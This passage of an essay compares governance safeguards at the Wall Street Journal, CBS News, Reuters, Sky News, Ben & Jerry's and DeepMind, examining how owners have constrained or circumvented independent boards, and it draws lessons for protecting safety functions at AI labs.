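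*WSJ's Committee of the Absurd* (CJR, 2008) argued scathingly that the committee was waiting for a complaint that would never come. This was harsh on a body that was only a few months old and had obtained an apology and tighter rules from a powerful owner, but the criticism of its design is harder to answer.

### Why editors settle

Evans and Brauchli both had a guarantee against dismissal, and both agreed to leave. An editor in their position who was certain of the committee's support could refuse to go and keep the job, but would then work under an owner who wanted somebody else and who set the newsroom's budget. A settlement offers a dignified exit and perhaps money or another post. Most people would at least consider it, and many would be sensible to accept.

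The guarantee gives the editor more leverage in that negotiation, because an owner who cannot simply dismiss the editor has to offer more. But the benefit goes to the editor personally. The readers the guarantee is meant to protect have no part in the bargain and may never learn what the dispute was about. Once the editor signs, the outsiders who could enforce the guarantee lose their best witness. The editor also has little reason to ask them to enforce it, and may have promised not to.

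A lab that protects its head of safety from dismissal would have the same weakness. The outside body could have the right to approve any departure, including a resignation, before the two sides agree terms. It could also interview the departing person in private and investigate without waiting for a complaint. These powers would not keep an unhappy person in the job, but they would prevent the owner from presenting the outside body with a finished deal. The power to reject a successor also matters, if the outside body is willing to leave the post empty for a while.

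### Stories that hurt the owner

The Journal still published reporting that went against Murdoch's interests after he bought it. In 2015 it exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, in which he had personally invested about $125 million. The reporter, John Carreyrou, later wrote that Theranos's founder had asked Murdoch to stop the story, and that Murdoch had replied that he trusted the paper's editors.

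In July 2025 the Journal reported that a 2003 birthday album for Jeffrey Epstein, the financier later charged with sex trafficking, contained a suggestive letter bearing Donald Trump's name. The Journal's editor by then was Emma Tucker, who had supported the release of the Times undertakings. Trump, who denies writing the letter, said publicly that he had asked Murdoch to stop the story and that Murdoch had said he would "take care of it". The Journal published the story anyway, and Trump sued the paper and Murdoch for $10 billion.

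Judge Darrin Gayles dismissed Trump's lawsuit against the Journal in April 2026 but allowed him to refile (Associated Press, *Judge dismisses Trump's $10 billion lawsuit against Wall Street Journal*, 2026). On 31 October he dismissed it permanently. He ruled that Trump had not shown "actual malice", meaning that the Journal knew its story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility (Collins, *'Grasping at straws'*, 2026). The Journal's lawyers had insisted throughout that the story was true (Fiallo, *Judge Tosses Trump Defamation Lawsuit Over Epstein Letter*, 2026).

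The owner stood to lose a fortune in one case and a president's goodwill in the other, so these examples are good evidence that the Journal's editors have had real freedom. They are weaker evidence that the special committee protected that freedom, because it played no known part in either story. Murdoch may have held back because interference would have damaged a valuable newspaper, as News UK argued in London. The committee could still have helped by making interference riskier. It outlasted the criticism of 2008. After journalists at Murdoch's British papers were found to have hacked telephones, it reviewed the Journal in 2011 and reported no evidence of wrongdoing there (Insurance Journal, 2011). It was still filling vacancies in late 2016 (Dow Jones Special Committee, 2016).

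### CBS News and its promises to a regulator

CBS News came under pressure before it changed hands. Trump had sued CBS over how 60 Minutes, its best-known current affairs programme, edited an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. Meanwhile, CBS's parent company, Paramount, needed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, to approve its $8 billion merger with Skydance, a film company run by David Ellison.

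Bill Owens, the head of 60 Minutes, resigned in April 2025. Unlike Brauchli, he gave his reason openly, telling his staff that he could no longer make independent decisions about the programme. But CBS had no outside committee to take up his complaint. Paramount said that the lawsuit was unrelated to the merger. It then paid $16 million to settle (Michigan Public, 2025), and the FCC approved the merger on 24 July.

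The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records Skydance's promises that CBS's reporting would be "fair, unbiased, and fact-based" and that the new company's programmes would reflect a range of political viewpoints. Skydance also promised that, for at least two years, an ombudsman would receive complaints of bias and report to the president of the new Paramount. It said this would promote transparency and accountability. The merging companies said that new capital would also help safeguard journalistic independence.

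Despite that language, Skydance was promising a regulator that the owner would keep an eye on the journalists. This was almost the reverse of Murdoch's promises at The Times and the Journal, which restrained the owner to protect the editors. The Center for American Rights, a conservative legal group, had asked the FCC for an independent ombudsman or board with reliable funding, clear procedures and "real power", which would have been closer to the Dow Jones model. The ombudsman Skydance offered reports to management. In September 2025 the company gave the job to Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

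In January 2025 the companies told the FCC that any condition about viewpoints would improperly replace CBS's editorial judgment and amount to an attack on the First Amendment, but by July Skydance was offering commitments about viewpoints. Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted against the merger, accused the FCC of using its power to force the settlement and impose "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions". The majority described the commitments as voluntary and said the lawsuit was unrelated to its review.

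Public enforcement was an advantage for Britain's ring-fenced banks because the regulator wanted the separation to work. But the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, wanted CBS to change its coverage. A regulator with views on what a newsroom should report may be bad at protecting its independence.

### Disputes under the new owner

In October 2025 Ellison made Bari Weiss, founder of the news and opinion site The Free Press, editor-in-chief of CBS News, reporting directly to him. He didn't need anyone outside the company to approve the appointment. In December she pulled a 60 Minutes report shortly before it was due to air. The report was about a prison in El Salvador where the Trump administration had sent deported migrants. The correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, told colleagues the decision was political. Weiss said the report was not ready and needed more effort to get the administration's side.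 CBS broadcast it in January 2026 with additional material from the government.

In June 2026 Weiss carried out a mass firing at 60 Minutes, according to Raw Story's *Bari Weiss's head on block as as senior CBS execs push* (2026). In September, Swann's *How Bari Weiss Responded After A 60 Minutes Veteran Confronted Her* (2026) reported that Bill Whitaker, a veteran correspondent, had described meeting Weiss to discuss her "interference". The following month 60 Minutes aired Lesley Stahl's report on violence by Israeli settlers in the West Bank, but only after a "contentious" editing process with Weiss. Stahl had considered quitting, according to Raw Story's *CBS star weighed quitting as ‘heated’ Bari Weiss clash upended ‘60 Minutes’* (2026).

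Much of this account comes from unnamed insiders, often through a single media newsletter, Status. An editor-in-chief is supposed to question reports before they air, and a demanding one will annoy correspondents whatever her politics. Both disputed reports reached viewers. The public evidence does not show that Ellison ordered any particular change.

He may not have needed to, because an owner who can freely choose the editor can influence the coverage without giving instructions. That is why the agreements at The Times and the Journal covered appointments as well as dismissals. CBS's correspondents can argue with Weiss, complain to an ombudsman who answers to management, or leave. Skydance's commitment to have an ombudsman runs for only two years, so it could end in the second half of 2027.

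## The Reuters veto share and the Sky News funding guarantee

The special committee at The Wall Street Journal can block a change of editor, but the owner still sets the newsroom's budget. Two other news organisations have protections that limit the owner's larger powers. At Reuters, the international news agency, trustees hold a veto share that lets them block the owner from selling the newsroom. Sky News, a British television channel, has a guaranteed minimum budget until late 2028 and an independent board that can enforce the guarantee.

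### The Trust Principles and the Founders Share

In 1941, the two British newspaper bodies that owned Reuters agreed on five principles for it, according to Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*. The first is that Reuters must never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group, or faction". Others require it to stay independent and unbiased, to supply reliable news, and to consider the many interests it serves outside the media. The fifth, a commercial principle, requires Reuters to spare no effort to develop its services and keep its leading position in the industry.

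Reuters listed its shares in London and on Nasdaq in 1984, so a rich buyer could in theory take it over. To prevent this, it set up a separate company to hold a single Founders Share. That company's directors, known as trustees, must ensure as far as possible that Reuters follows the principles.

The owner has little influence over who becomes a trustee. A nomination committee proposes candidates, and the board of trustees appoints them. Two of the committee's members join after consultation with the European Court of Human Rights and have historically been judges of that court. The others are trustees, representatives of British and Australian press associations and, according to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), one representative of the company's board. Trustees serve three-year terms for up to nine years.

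Thomson and Reuters' *Recommended Transaction*, the 2007 announcement of their merger, sets out how the share originally worked. Nobody was allowed to hold 15% or more of Reuters. If somebody did, the directors had to make them sell the excess and had to suspend their votes until they did. If anyone gained or sought control of 30% of the votes, the trustees could cast as many votes as they needed to pass or defeat any shareholder resolution. They could also defeat any change to the parts of the company's constitution that dealt with the principles. Unlike the shares held by Anthropic's trust, the share did not let them elect directors.

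### How the trustees let Thomson in

In May 2007 Thomson, a Canadian publisher of legal and financial information, agreed to buy Reuters for £8.7 billion. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the combined business, more than three times the limit. The trustees had enough votes to stop the deal but backed it. In *Reuters OKs $17.6 billion takeover by Thomson*, Wardell called their support a crucial first step.

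The trustees exempted Woodbridge from both the 15% and the 30% limits for as long as the Thomson family controls it. In return, the Trust Principles and the Founders Share would cover the whole merged group, including Thomson's old businesses, and Woodbridge promised to use its votes to support the principles. Woodbridge had to tell the trustees in advance how it would vote on any shareholder resolution. If the trustees thought its vote would conflict with the principles and the two sides could not agree, the dispute would go to binding international arbitration, and the shareholders' meeting would wait for the result. Woodbridge could not buy so many shares that the business was no longer publicly traded. The company also had to consult the trustees' chairman before appointing or removing the editor-in-chief.

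Unions accused Reuters of "riding a coach and horses through the trust's principles", according to Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007). Their complaint is hard to dismiss, because a family company with 53% of the shares is "one interest". The unions also feared job cuts. The two companies expected to save more than $500 million a year by combining, mainly on technology, bought-in content and corporate services, and nothing in the principles protected jobs.

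The trustees could cite the fifth principle in support of the deal. The Mail & Guardian reported that the merged company would have 34% of the financial information market, just ahead of Bloomberg's 33%. A larger company might also be better able to pay for reporting. Even so, the trustees let a buyer exceed the ownership limit, replacing a simple rule with promises and procedures that are harder to enforce. The family's stake has since grown to about 70%.

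### What the share can do against the present owner

The Founders Share still carries extra votes, but the trustees can use them only against a buyer they have not approved. They have irrevocably approved Woodbridge for as long as the family controls it. If the family held 40% of the votes and an outsider bought 31%, the 2007 terms would give the trustees enough votes to outvote the outsider. The family currently holds 70%, which makes a hostile takeover impossible.

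The extra votes would matter if the family wanted to sell. The 2007 terms apply the old limits to any shares the family sells to outsiders, so it could not simply pass a controlling stake to a government or a technology company. If its stake fell to 35% or less, the trustees could again pass or defeat any resolution when someone sought control.

The trustees' consent rights constrain the family more directly. Thomson Reuters needs their written consent to sell Reuters to an unrelated buyer, to make material acquisitions or disposals within it, or to change the parts of its charter that concern the Founders Share. The 2007 announcement listed no veto over a sale of the newsroom. In 2013 the trustees' chairman, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, said they would intervene if the family tried to sell it, according to The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013). The veto probably became explicit in October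 2018, when the company amended its articles to deal with the trustees' consent rights.

In its annual report, the company lists the Founders Share as a risk and warns investors that the trustees may prevent a change of control and that their aims may conflict with its "other business objectives". This is better evidence that the veto is binding than any speech about independence, because a company has no reason to exaggerate such a risk to its shareholders.

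In daily journalism the trustees have much less power. The Reuters trustees only have a right to be consulted on a new editor, whereas the Dow Jones committee must approve one. The Reuters trustees must meet at least twice a year. In 2014 Ellemann-Jensen told a meeting in London that they were not "some kind of a committee that receives complaints" and judges them (The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014)). A reporter who suspected an executive of killing a story could tell the trustees, but should not expect a ruling from them. The company's directors need only have "due regard" to the principles, as far as their other duties allow.

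### Thirty years of income

A veto over the sale of a newsroom does little good if the newsroom runs out of money. Reuters faced that danger in 2018, when Thomson Reuters agreed to sell a majority of its financial data business to a group led by the investment firm Blackstone. Reuters supplied news to that business, so the sale would have turned an internal customer into an outside company that could buy its news elsewhere.

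The buyers agreed to license Reuters news for 30 years and to pay at least $325 million a year, according to WatersTechnology's *Thomson Reuters, Blackstone Agree $20B Financial & Risk Unit Spin-Off*. That comes to at least $9.75 billion over the term. The contract remained in force after the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) bought the data business, by then called Refinitiv, in January 2021, and it is due to run until 2048 (RTTNews' *Thomson Reuters, Blackstone affiliates close sale of Refinitiv to London Stock Exchange*).

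An agreement of December 2020 between the trustees, Thomson Reuters and Reuters stops the parent from collecting the money and spending it elsewhere, which the contract alone would not do. Reuters must invest all the licence fees in its own business. It needs the trustees' consent to accept any change to the contract that would reduce the annual fee or significantly raise its costs without reimbursement. It must also remain a separate unit with access to the group's capital and shared services. An AI lab could similarly seek a long contract for computing power that its parent could not reduce without an outsider's agreement.

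The protection has limits. The parent can still cut any other money it gives Reuters. The agreement also reserves the fees for the Reuters business as a whole, which includes an events company, and does not say how much must be spent on reporting. Reuters also now depends on LSEG, because it can reach financial firms only through LSEG's products. But LSEG is a customer with a contract and has no votes to replace Reuters' management.

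Thomson Reuters kept the newsroom when it sold most of the data business in 2018, even though the buyers valued the news enough to pay for 30 years of it. Fear of a fight with the trustees may have discouraged a sale of the newsroom. The family may equally have wanted to keep a famous news agency, in which case the veto made no difference. The deal is good evidence that the newsroom's supporters could secure its income, but much weaker evidence that they could have defied the owner.

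### The promises to Sky News

Sky News got its guarantee because two American companies were competing to buy its parent, the broadcaster Sky. One was Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox, which needed a British minister's approval. To get it, Fox proposed to sell Sky News to Disney. Disney promised to run the channel for 15 years and not to sell it during that period without a minister's consent. The proposal also included funding of at least £100 million a year, with operating costs protected in real terms, according to Advanced Television's *Disney commits to Sky News funding*.

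The other bidder, the cable company Comcast, said in its April offer document, *Rule 2.7 announcement* (2018), that it intended to spend at least as much on Sky News each year for ten years as Sky had spent in 2016/17. In May it gave undertakings that guaranteed inflation-adjusted funding for only five years. Comcast won the auction in September, and on 5 December it and Sky extended the guarantee to ten years in a deed poll, a formal promise that its beneficiaries can enforce against whoever made it. Sky announced the four members of the new Sky News Board the same day. Three had backgrounds in journalism or broadcasting regulation, and the fourth was a Barclays banker who had once worked as an ITV journalist.

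The board's powers resemble those of the Dow Jones committee. Under Sky's published terms of reference, a majority of the board must approve the appointment or removal of the head of Sky News, the head's pay, and any material change to the head's authority or reporting line. The board must also approve changes to the editorial guidelines. If anyone at Comcast or Sky outside the editorial and compliance staff tries to influence a story, the head must tell the board, which reports the matter to Comcast's own board and discloses it in a public annual report. Disclosure gives executives a good reason not to interfere, but the rule relies on the head to report powerful colleagues. That is easier when those colleagues cannot dismiss the head or cut the head's pay on their own.

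Unlike the Dow Jones committee, the board also monitors the budget. It can decide by majority vote to enforce the deed. Its members must be independent of Comcast, and one can be removed only by a unanimous vote of the others, for serious misconduct or loss of independence. Sky and Comcast cannot change the terms of reference without the approval of a majority of the board. The terms do not specify who chooses new members.

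### Before the guarantee runs out

The main weakness of the Sky News arrangement is that it ends in late 2028. Comcast can wait until then without persuading the board to release it, whereas Murdoch's company had to persuade the government to release it from its obligations over The Times.

The board was still publishing its annual statements in July 2025, according to Sky News' *Announcement in Respect of Financial Period 1 July 2023* (2025). By then the channel was preparing for the end of the guarantee. It loses money, and in 2025 it was considering paid subscriptions, RXTV info reported. Sky was also expected to shift resources from live and breaking news to longer-lasting premium reporting and analysis. In February 2026 the channel planned to cut a few senior behind-the-scenes jobs as it focused on digital content (Deadline's *Sky News Puts Handful Of Senior Jobs At Risk* (2026)).

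None of this necessarily breaks the guarantee, which covers total spending, so Sky can cut jobs in one part of the newsroom and spend the money in another. A digital strategy may be sensible editorial planning, since audiences for live television are shrinking. But commercial aims are influencing the newsroom while the guarantee is still in force, and the editors have to plan for a year when the owner may pay less.

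In June 2026 Sky's owner, Comcast, announced that it would put NBCUniversal, its American media business, and Sky into a separate listed company (WTOP News' *Comcast plans to split into two public companies* (2026)). It expected to complete the split in about a year. Sky gave the 2018 commitments alongside Comcast, so it should remain bound by them under a new parent.

In July Sky agreed to buy the television channels and streaming service of ITV, Britain's main commercial broadcaster, for £1.6 billion. It promised that ITV News and Sky News would keep "distinct editorial identities" until at least 2030, according to *ITV News to remain distinct from Sky News* (Brooker, 2026). That promise lasts longer than the funding guarantee for Sky News, but Sky could keep it and still cut the news budget heavily. Sky expects to save about £200 million a year by the end of the third year after the deal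 closes, and says most of the savings will come from areas such as marketing and technology. If regulators and shareholders approve the purchase and it closes in late 2027 as planned, Sky will still have about two years of cost-cutting left when the funding guarantee expires.

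## Ben & Jerry's under Unilever and Magnum

Ben & Jerry's was known for its political campaigning. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed that a board it did not control would look after the company's social mission. Unlike the Sky News guarantee, this protection had no end date. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, later said this permanence set the deal apart from other purchases of socially responsible businesses: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." However, by January 2026 the board had no independent directors left.

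Unilever held all the shares, so there were no minority shareholders to object to what it did. The board first sued Unilever in 2022, and the documents from the two lawsuits describe in detail how the board lost its power. Many of them contain allegations that no court has yet tested.

### What Unilever promised

In 2000, Unilever agreed to pay $326 million for Ben & Jerry's, which had annual sales of $237 million (Unilever, 2000). The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had tried to assemble their own bid and said they would have preferred to stay independent, according to McQuiston's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (2026). The full merger agreement is public because Cohen filed it in a later lawsuit as an exhibit to his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022).

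Conopco, Unilever's American subsidiary, became the sole shareholder and could ordinarily have replaced the directors at will, but the agreement took most of that power away. It created a board of eleven, with seven independent "Class I" directors, two chosen by a company called Meadowbrook Lane, one chosen by Conopco, and the chief executive. Directors serve one-year terms. Each year the Class I directors choose the candidates for their own seats by majority vote, and Conopco must elect them. Conopco must remove a Class I director if a majority of that class asks in writing, and may not remove one otherwise.

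The board has "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the essential integrity of the brand. It can stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing material or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably decides that the step is inconsistent with the brand's integrity. A safety board at an AI lab would want a similar power over new models. The board also decides the part of top executives' bonuses that depends on social performance, which gives it some influence over them.

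Unilever kept control of finance, operations and everything else that the agreement did not assign to the board. It appoints, pays and removes the chief executive, but must first consult a committee of the board in good faith. The chief executive draws up an annual business plan, and if Unilever and the board cannot agree on the plan, Unilever decides.

Ben & Jerry's also had to keep giving money to charity. The payment started at $1.1 million a year and rises with producer prices and with growth in the volume of ice cream sold since 1999. If prices had risen by 50% and volume had doubled, the company would owe $1.1 million × 1.5 × 2, or $3.3 million. The board decides how much of this goes to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity that the company has funded since 1985. After the first ten years, the payments continue unless the foundation's "activities and performance" stop being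 "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

### The West Bank decision

The arrangement seems to have worked tolerably well for about twenty years. The Class I directors say in a joint court brief with the foundation (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026) that the board prevented the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. This is their own account of their successes. Most of these disputes also concerned the quality of the ice cream, which Unilever had its own reasons to protect.

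In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, citing human rights. Its directors say that Unilever supported the decision at first. Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, sued over the end of a 34-year business relationship, and that investors sued Unilever for allegedly misleading them about the board's decision. Unilever then reached a deal with Zinger that kept the ice cream on sale. The deal gave him the right to use the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic but not in English, according to Legal Insurrection's *Court Denies Ben & Jerry's Request to Stop Unilever's Already-Consummated Sale*.

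The board had not consented to the deal. The agreement lets the board veto uses of the trademark, but it describes this veto as a power to stop the chief executive, and Unilever had made the deal itself. On 1 July 2022 the board voted five to two to sue, with Unilever's two appointees voting against. Unilever replied that it had been entitled to make the deal, which had already closed. In August Judge Andrew Carter refused to block the deal and called the claimed harm to the brand "speculative", according to JTA's *Ben & Jerry's loses bid to block its ice cream* (2022).

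The two sides settled in December 2022. The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reports that sales would continue across Israel and the West Bank. In return, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and work with it in good faith. It also agreed to give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. A later amendment added a commitment of $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever got what it wanted immediately, but the board might have to enforce the further promises it received.

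### Gaza, Trump and the chief executive

In December 2023 the board and the company's managers proposed a public statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. The directors allege that Unilever blocked it, threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they went ahead, and then blocked three more statements about Gaza within six months. They sued again in November 2024.

Unilever had commercial reasons to worry about the war. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had lost sales in Muslim-majority countries such as Indonesia because of anger at Western policy towards Israel. Unilever's chief executive, Hein Schumacher, had said in February that the company took no position on such matters but that Ben & Jerry's had an independent board and "sometimes they give their views". If the directors' account is right, Unilever was by then preventing the board from giving its views on Gaza.

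The next clash was over a post about the minimum wage, healthcare, abortion and climate change, planned for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. According to the directors, Peter ter Kulve, the head of Unilever's ice-cream business, blocked the post because it mentioned Trump. Unilever told Fortune (2025) that it denied these "meritless allegations" and looked forward to presenting the facts in court.

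Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, had started at the company as a tour guide more than thirty years earlier. The directors allege that ter Kulve told him in February 2024 to fix his board and added, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." They quote a performance review that criticised Stever for "repeatedly" giving way to the board. On 3 March 2025 Unilever told the board it intended to replace him. According to the directors, it allowed four days for a response, although the consultation committee did not yet exist. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily.

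The board could not keep Stever because the 2000 agreement gave it only a right to be consulted. If the directors' account is accurate, Unilever failed to honor even that right. But Unilever could have consulted the board fully and made the same decision, and the next chief executive would still have known that Unilever could dismiss him. Greenfield left Ben & Jerry's in September 2025 after 47 years, saying that Unilever had stifled the company's independence to speak on social issues, according to Chapman's *Jerry of Ben & Jerry's quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed 'independence'* (2025).

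### The audit of the foundation

On 9 April 2025, five days after the directors filed an expanded complaint, Unilever demanded an audit of the foundation. Unilever described the audit as routine. The foundation's lawyer, Asay (2025), told the court that Unilever had paid the foundation more than $68 million since 2000 without ever asking for one, and that the foundation already published an independent audit every year.

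Unilever had some grounds for asking questions. The agreement made the payments depend on the foundation's conduct, which Unilever could hardly judge without information. According to a news report that Asay quotes, Unilever executives had privately identified several foundation grants to the Oakland Institute, a charity run by Mittal. Mittal was also a trustee of the foundation, and grants to a trustee's employer are a conflict of interest even if everyone behaves honestly. The foundation formally adopted a written conflict-of-interest policy only after the audit.

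Unilever's handling of the audit is harder to defend. It withheld most of the money due in May 2025 until the auditors had finished. According to Asay, Unilever had promised to share the auditors' report, but both it and its successor refused, and neither claimed that the auditors had found financial wrongdoing. In December the successor company said it would withhold all the foundation's funding unless the foundation accepted new terms, including retroactive term limits for trustees and a broad right to reject new trustees on grounds of reputation. Since the foundation had no other regular source of income, the owner could threaten its existence while leaving it legally independent.

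### How the independent directors lost their seats

Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company on 6 December 2025 and kept a 19.9% stake. According to the directors, Magnum had told investors that Ben & Jerry's unusual governance would not change. Within ten days, Magnum had adopted new rules on who could serve on the board, including a nine-year limit that counted service from before the rule existed.

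The limit disqualified Mittal, who had joined in 2008, and two other directors, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson. The others had to sign a new code of conduct. The directors objected that it would have let Magnum inspect personal phones they used for company business. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight board members had gone by late January, and that the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever.

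The Class I directors had meanwhile nominated Chris Miller, formerly the company's head of social mission, to join them. According to the directors, Ter Kulve, by then Magnum's chief executive, called this "excellent news". Days later, Magnum rejected Miller under bylaws it had amended after his nomination. It also changed the rules so the board could meet without any independent directors.

A nine-year limit is conventional, as the rules for ring-fenced banks and Reuters' trustees show. But the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's choose their own successors, so removing them all within weeks left nobody to choose new ones. Magnum could have avoided this by phasing the limit in over several years.

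Before the spin-off, Unilever had also opened an "integrity" investigation into Mittal. The directors allege that the company's general counsel offered her a prominent post at a charity it funded if she resigned and they dropped the lawsuit. If so, Unilever offered her the sort of settlement that Harold Evans and Marcus Brauchli accepted at their newspapers. Mittal stayed until Magnum disqualified her.

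### The owners' defence

Magnum argues it removed no one. In a January filing described in ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle*, it said some directors had become "ineligible" because they had served too long, and others, including Mittal, because of misconduct or breaches of policy. It also said it was entitled to amend the bylaws. The owners contend that the new rules partly restated existing requirements, and that the directors gave up their right to object by accepting earlier bylaw changes in 2022. The directors dispute both points.

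The 2000 agreement gives Magnum some support. An exhibit reserves bylaw changes to Conopco and the board, but it is unclear which of them decides. Every director also had to follow Unilever's code of conduct, so the owner could reasonably investigate a complaint about a director. In September 2026 Magnum accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reported that Mittal had sued Unilever in March, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving.

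Even so, the directors seem to have the better argument about removal. The agreement sets no maximum term, and its definition of an "Ineligible Director" covers only people who were on the board when the parties signed it. If an owner can disqualify a director by writing a new rule, its promise not to remove directors gives them very little protection. The owner could instead have shown its evidence against Mittal to the other independent directors and asked them to vote on her removal.

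The argument that the board exceeded its remit is stronger in some disputes than in others. The owners say the social mission must be nonpartisan, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), and the company's mission statement describes it as "progressive, nonpartisan". A post naming Trump on his inauguration day arguably falls outside that description, although Ben & Jerry's had criticised him before, with a flavour called Pecan Resist. The ceasefire statement fits the mission better, because the mission statement criticises American military spending and supports "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice".

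The board's veto lets it stop certain uses of the brand, but the 2000 agreement does not clearly let it make the company publish anything. The directors rely on the 2022 settlement, which they say confirmed their authority over public statements about the social mission. Unilever could reasonably complain that it, and not the directors, bore the risk of lawsuits and lost sales from political positions, but it had agreed to the board's design in order to buy the company.

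Magnum says it will appoint a "refreshed" board with an independent chair and an independent majority, and will keep funding a grant-giving foundation. It describes its changes as standard corporate governance. When Cohen accused Magnum in June 2026 of destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising Trump, the company replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice", according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026). If Magnum chooses the new board members, as the directors allege it plans to, those members will owe their seats to the company they are supposed to restrain, however independent they may be as individuals.

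### The ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He also replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant. Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* reports that the dismissed claims mostly concerned how Ben & Jerry's operates. Castel dismissed them mainly because he found that the Class I directors and the foundation had no standing to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, whether or not Unilever had silenced it.

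The merger agreement was between Conopco and Ben & Jerry's itself. If Conopco broke its promises, Ben & Jerry's had a claim, but someone had to bring it in the company's name. According to the directors, Unilever at first argued that only Unilever could do so. After Stever's departure, it said that the chief executive could too. The directors replied that Unilever would never sue itself and that a chief executive it had appointed would be unlikely to sue it. They argued that a board with "primary responsibility" for the mission must be able to defend it in court, or the promises would be illusory.

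Castel acknowledged that the clauses giving the board its authority were "in tension" with those limiting the directors' power to sue. But he held that the agreement set out the board's powers "exhaustively" and did not include the right to sue on the company's behalf (opinion quoted in DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*).

The agreement's own list of who else may enforce its promises makes the result easier to understand.

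| Promise | Who may enforce it, besides Conopco and Ben & Jerry's |
|---|---|
| Removal of directors | Anyone on the board just before the alleged breach |
| Appointment of directors | The same people, or a nominee who was refused a seat |
| Jobs, a living wage, a base in Vermont and a fund for small suppliers | Two named individuals acting together, with their reasonable legal fees paid by Conopco |
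| A one-off gift of at least $5 million to the foundation | The foundation |
| Social mission, brand integrity, consultation on the chief executive and annual donations | Nobody |

The drafters let other people enforce the promise on employees' wages, and even arranged to pay for the lawsuit, but they did neither for the social mission. Because they listed so carefully who could enforce a promise, a judge has good reason not to add anyone else. The Wall Street Journal's special committee, by contrast, can sue the owner.

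Two claims survived in full, both over money allegedly due under the 2022 settlement. One is for $2.5 million and the other concerns the annual payments for Palestinian almond farmers. The Class I directors can pursue these claims on their own behalf, probably because they were parties to the settlement. Unilever and Magnum had agreed that the claims could proceed for now.

The directors may also challenge the new eligibility rules. The agreement lets former directors enforce the clause on removal, so Magnum could not end their right to sue by removing them from the board. Magnum stressed that Castel had let the remaining claims proceed without ruling on their merits (Mishra, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*, 2026). If the directors win this claim and recover their seats, they will again have primary responsibility for the social mission, but under Castel's ruling they still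 could not sue in the company's name if Magnum ignored them.

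## DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind's founders obtained promises when they sold their company to Google in early 2014, but neither side has published the contract, whereas the directors of Ben & Jerry's could show a judge the agreement that Unilever had signed. Most public information about the DeepMind contract comes from people who took part, and the account of its most ambitious terms comes from a single unnamed source.

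DeepMind was a four-year-old London company when Google bought it for £400 million. It had no product to sell and was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical computer program that could match people at almost any intellectual task. Mark Zuckerberg wanted the company for Facebook. Elon Musk also tried to buy it, but DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, pointed out that Musk did not have enough computing power. Google had enough. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, described the sale at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*.

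### The terms of the sale

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the lab until June 2026, quotes Hassabis as saying that the acquisition agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". The promise covered much more than weapons, since armies and spy agencies also use software for logistics, translation and analysis.

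A second contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, dealt with AGI. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, revealed the agreement, relying on one person familiar with the deal. According to a summary by 9to5Google, the agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might build.

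If that is right, the founders got a remarkable concession on paper. DeepMind's ethics board would have controlled the company's most valuable invention, a much greater power than the Ben & Jerry's board had in being able to object to a new flavour. However, the ethics board would gain that control only once AGI existed, and researchers still disagree about what would count as it. Until then, Google owned the company and could replace its directors. It is also unclear who could have enforced the agreement. If only Google and DeepMind signed it, Google controlled both parties as soon as the sale closed. The Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their case because of a similar problem.

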